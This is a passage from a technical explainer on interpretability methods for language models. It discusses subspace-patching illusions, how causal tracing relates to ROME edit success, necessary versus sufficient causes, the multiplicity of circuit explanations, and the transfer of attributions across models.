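An edit can also change the answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this happens when researchers copy part of a state from one prompt to another. Suppose a state has two entries, $(a, b)$, and the margin is $3 + 4b$, so only $b$ can affect it. Across prompts, $a$ varies but $b$ is always 0.

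Suppose prompt A produces the state (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0). Copying the whole state from B into A leaves the margin at 3. Copying only the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the answer. This component is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in B, so the copy adds (−1, −1) to A's state, giving (0, −1) and a margin of −1. The answer changes because the edit sets the second coordinate, $b$, to a value that no prompt produces. The edit is also smaller than the one made by copying the whole state, so a check for unusually large changes would miss it.

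*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case from the name-completion task. Copying one learned direction in an MLP block reduced the margin by 46.7%, while copying the block's whole output did not reduce it (−8% on the same measure). According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), defenders of learned directions replied that such an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of using the direction for control, but those who make it give up the claim that the unedited model works that way.

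#### Location and editing success

Even an edit that reliably works may be weak evidence of where a model stores the relevant information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared editing success with localization results on 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. It located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the prompt's subject, restores the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers to their values from the run without noise, and measures how much of the answer's lost probability returns. In one example about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

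They edited the fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better in layers with a large tracing effect. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

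A lack of variation in the scores could partly explain the weak correlation, since edits at layer 6 averaged 99%. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

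Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers contribute. If so, causal tracing shows which states carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can replace it. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and tracing could still be correct even though its results don't correlate with editing success.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found the same problem with attention heads. Under a simple intervention, a set of heads believed to control truthfulness looked very different from 16 random heads. But after a search for the best intervention on each set, the random heads often worked just as well.

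The difference seems to come from how much each edit can change. An optimised edit can write almost any vector into the residual stream, and can do so from many places, whereas attention scaling can only increase what a head already takes from one position. Ortu and colleagues also chose L10H7 and L11H10 by their contributions before editing them, and tried only four scaling factors. When Campregher and colleagues scaled randomly chosen heads in layers 10 and 11, GPT-2 small still gave mostly false answers at factors up to 10. The success of Ortu and colleagues' edit is therefore better evidence for the named path than a successful ROME edit would be, though the missing logits leave that evidence incomplete.

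### Necessary and sufficient causes

Suppose a head H puts only a tiny weight on "Google". On the iPhone prompt, "Google" leads by 3, and H contributes −0.05 to that margin. Deleting the link raises the margin to 3.05. Multiplying its weight by 100 adds 99 × (−0.05), or about −5, so "Apple" wins by nearly 2. Suppose also that H's contribution is far too small to change the answer on any other text. A researcher who tried only the large factor would correctly report that H can switch the model from a false answer to a true one, even though H never decides the answer when the model runs unmodified.

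This is the strongest objection to using an edit to infer what ordinarily causes an answer, but for L10H7 and L11H10 it can be answered with the weaker edits. Doubling H's weight would move the margin by 0.05, whereas doubling the two real links more than tripled the number of factual answers. Setting the real links to zero cut factual answers from 412 to 65 out of 10,000, so at least 347 prompts lost their factual answer, about 84% of those that had one. The two links together were necessary for the factual answer on those prompts.

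On most of the remaining prompts, the model outputs "Google" with or without the links. Strengthening the links produces more factual answers, but these answers come from the edited model. They show that the links can control the outcome, as can H.

A component is necessary for an answer on a given prompt if removing it changes the answer. Researchers use "sufficient" in two senses. It can mean that strengthening a component is enough to change the answer, or that a component or group of components can produce the answer while everything else is switched off or fixed at an average. The name-completion circuit passed a test of the second kind of sufficiency by keeping most of the margin on its own.

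A component can matter to the model's choice without being necessary for it. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the margin for "Google" over "Apple", and all other components together contribute −2, so the margin is 4. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1, so "Google" still wins and neither head is necessary. Removing both leaves −2, and "Apple" wins. No other component compensates for a removed head in this example; such self-repair would hide the heads' importance even further. Reporting the change in the margin reveals each head's contribution here, since each removal lowers the margin by the full 3. With self-repair, the researcher would also need to remove groups of heads or hold later components fixed.

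### Several explanations for one behaviour

When two separate groups of components can each produce the answer, researchers who find one may present it as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues asked how often this could happen. They trained networks small enough for them to check every possible explanation, on tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

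For one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they tried two strategies:

- **Finding the parts first.** They ran each possible subnetwork on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and the neurons in each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates.
- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

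The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but didn't remove the problem.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks on logic tasks may be a poor guide to language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Searches using different inputs for the same task found different circuits, but these were interchangeable in function. This suggests that the circuits differ more in their parts than in what they compute.

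*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Small margins between answers could explain this pattern. If "Google" leads by only 0.5, any group that contributes more than 0.5 can reverse the answer, but few groups could reverse a lead of 5.

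Direct logit attribution doesn't have this ambiguity, because the run and the method of calculation determine each head's term. The ambiguity arises when a researcher picks a few heads and calls them the explanation, or assigns them an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues describe two ways forward. Researchers can state the purpose of the explanation and accept any that serves it, or they can demand more, for instance that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out.

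For L10H7, "copy suppression" and "support for facts" both fit the original iPhone results. When the first sentence contained the true answer, strengthening the same heads shifted the model away from that answer, which fits copy suppression but not support for facts. A new prompt can thus rule out an explanation that fit all the results from earlier prompts.

### Other prompts and other models

The best support for a general claim is a test on new prompts, with the heads and edits chosen in advance. Failures to transfer to other topics, formats and models count against such a claim. The claim can be narrowed in response, but even a narrow set of prompts may involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well while combining two distinct mechanisms. Circuits found on variants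 of one task sometimes worked poorly on the other variants. The paper's method therefore groups prompts by similar internal computation before looking for circuits. In the iPhone study, this grouping might have separated subjects that contain the answer from those that don't.

Extending a claim to another model is riskier, even when the two models give the same answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. On BoolQ, the median $r^2$ between two models was 0.718 for their margins, but 0.451 for their attributions to single sentences and 0.168 for attributions computed by deleting single words.

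Noise explains only part of this. Repeated measurements of attributions agreed at 0.913 or better, compared with 0.175 for shuffled attributions. Across open models, deleting a given sentence changed the final state by similar amounts ($r^2$ of 0.843), but the alignment of that change with the direction separating the two answers was much less consistent (0.201).

The headline gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions needs a qualification, because models that are usually right will agree on margins simply by giving "yes" questions high margins and "no" questions low ones. Looking only at questions whose true answer is "yes" lowered agreement on margins to 0.498, while agreement on attributions stayed at 0.428. Among "yes" questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was lower on margins (0.214) than on attributions (0.559). Matching answers can therefore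 exaggerate how similar two models are, but it doesn't follow that their reasons differ more than their confidence does.

An open model can still be informative about a closed one on some prompts. When one segment of the prompt strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen was 82% accurate at identifying the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Chance accuracy would be 29%, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was 63% accurate. On the other two-thirds of prompts, Qwen's accuracy was 47%. These tests deleted text from the input, so even the 82% result doesn't show that the two models use similar attention heads.

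### What each tool can establish

| Claim about the iPhone prompts | Logit inspection alone | Attention modification alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Google" leads "Apple" in the readout after a given layer | Yes | No |
| L10H7's direct contribution lowers the logit of "Google" | Yes | No |
| The answer depends on a given attention link | No | Yes, by removing the link |
| Strengthening a link can change the answer | No | Yes |
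| A link favours "Apple" by lowering "Google" in ordinary runs | No | No |

Testing the last claim requires both tools. Suppose direct attribution shows that a link contributes −1.1 to the margin, entirely by lowering the logit for "Google". If nothing later reacts, setting the link to zero should raise the margin by 1.1, again through the logit for "Google". A rise of 1.1 would support the named path at the strength the model normally uses. A rise of only 0.4 would mean that later components or the final normalisation offset 0.7 of the expected rise, and a fall would mean that the link's indirect effects outweigh its direct effect.

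Claims about when a model settles on an answer also need both a readout and an intervention, but activation patching tests these claims more directly than an attention edit does. To claim that a mechanism is the only one, a researcher would also have to search for alternatives, because neither a readout nor a successful edit rules them out.
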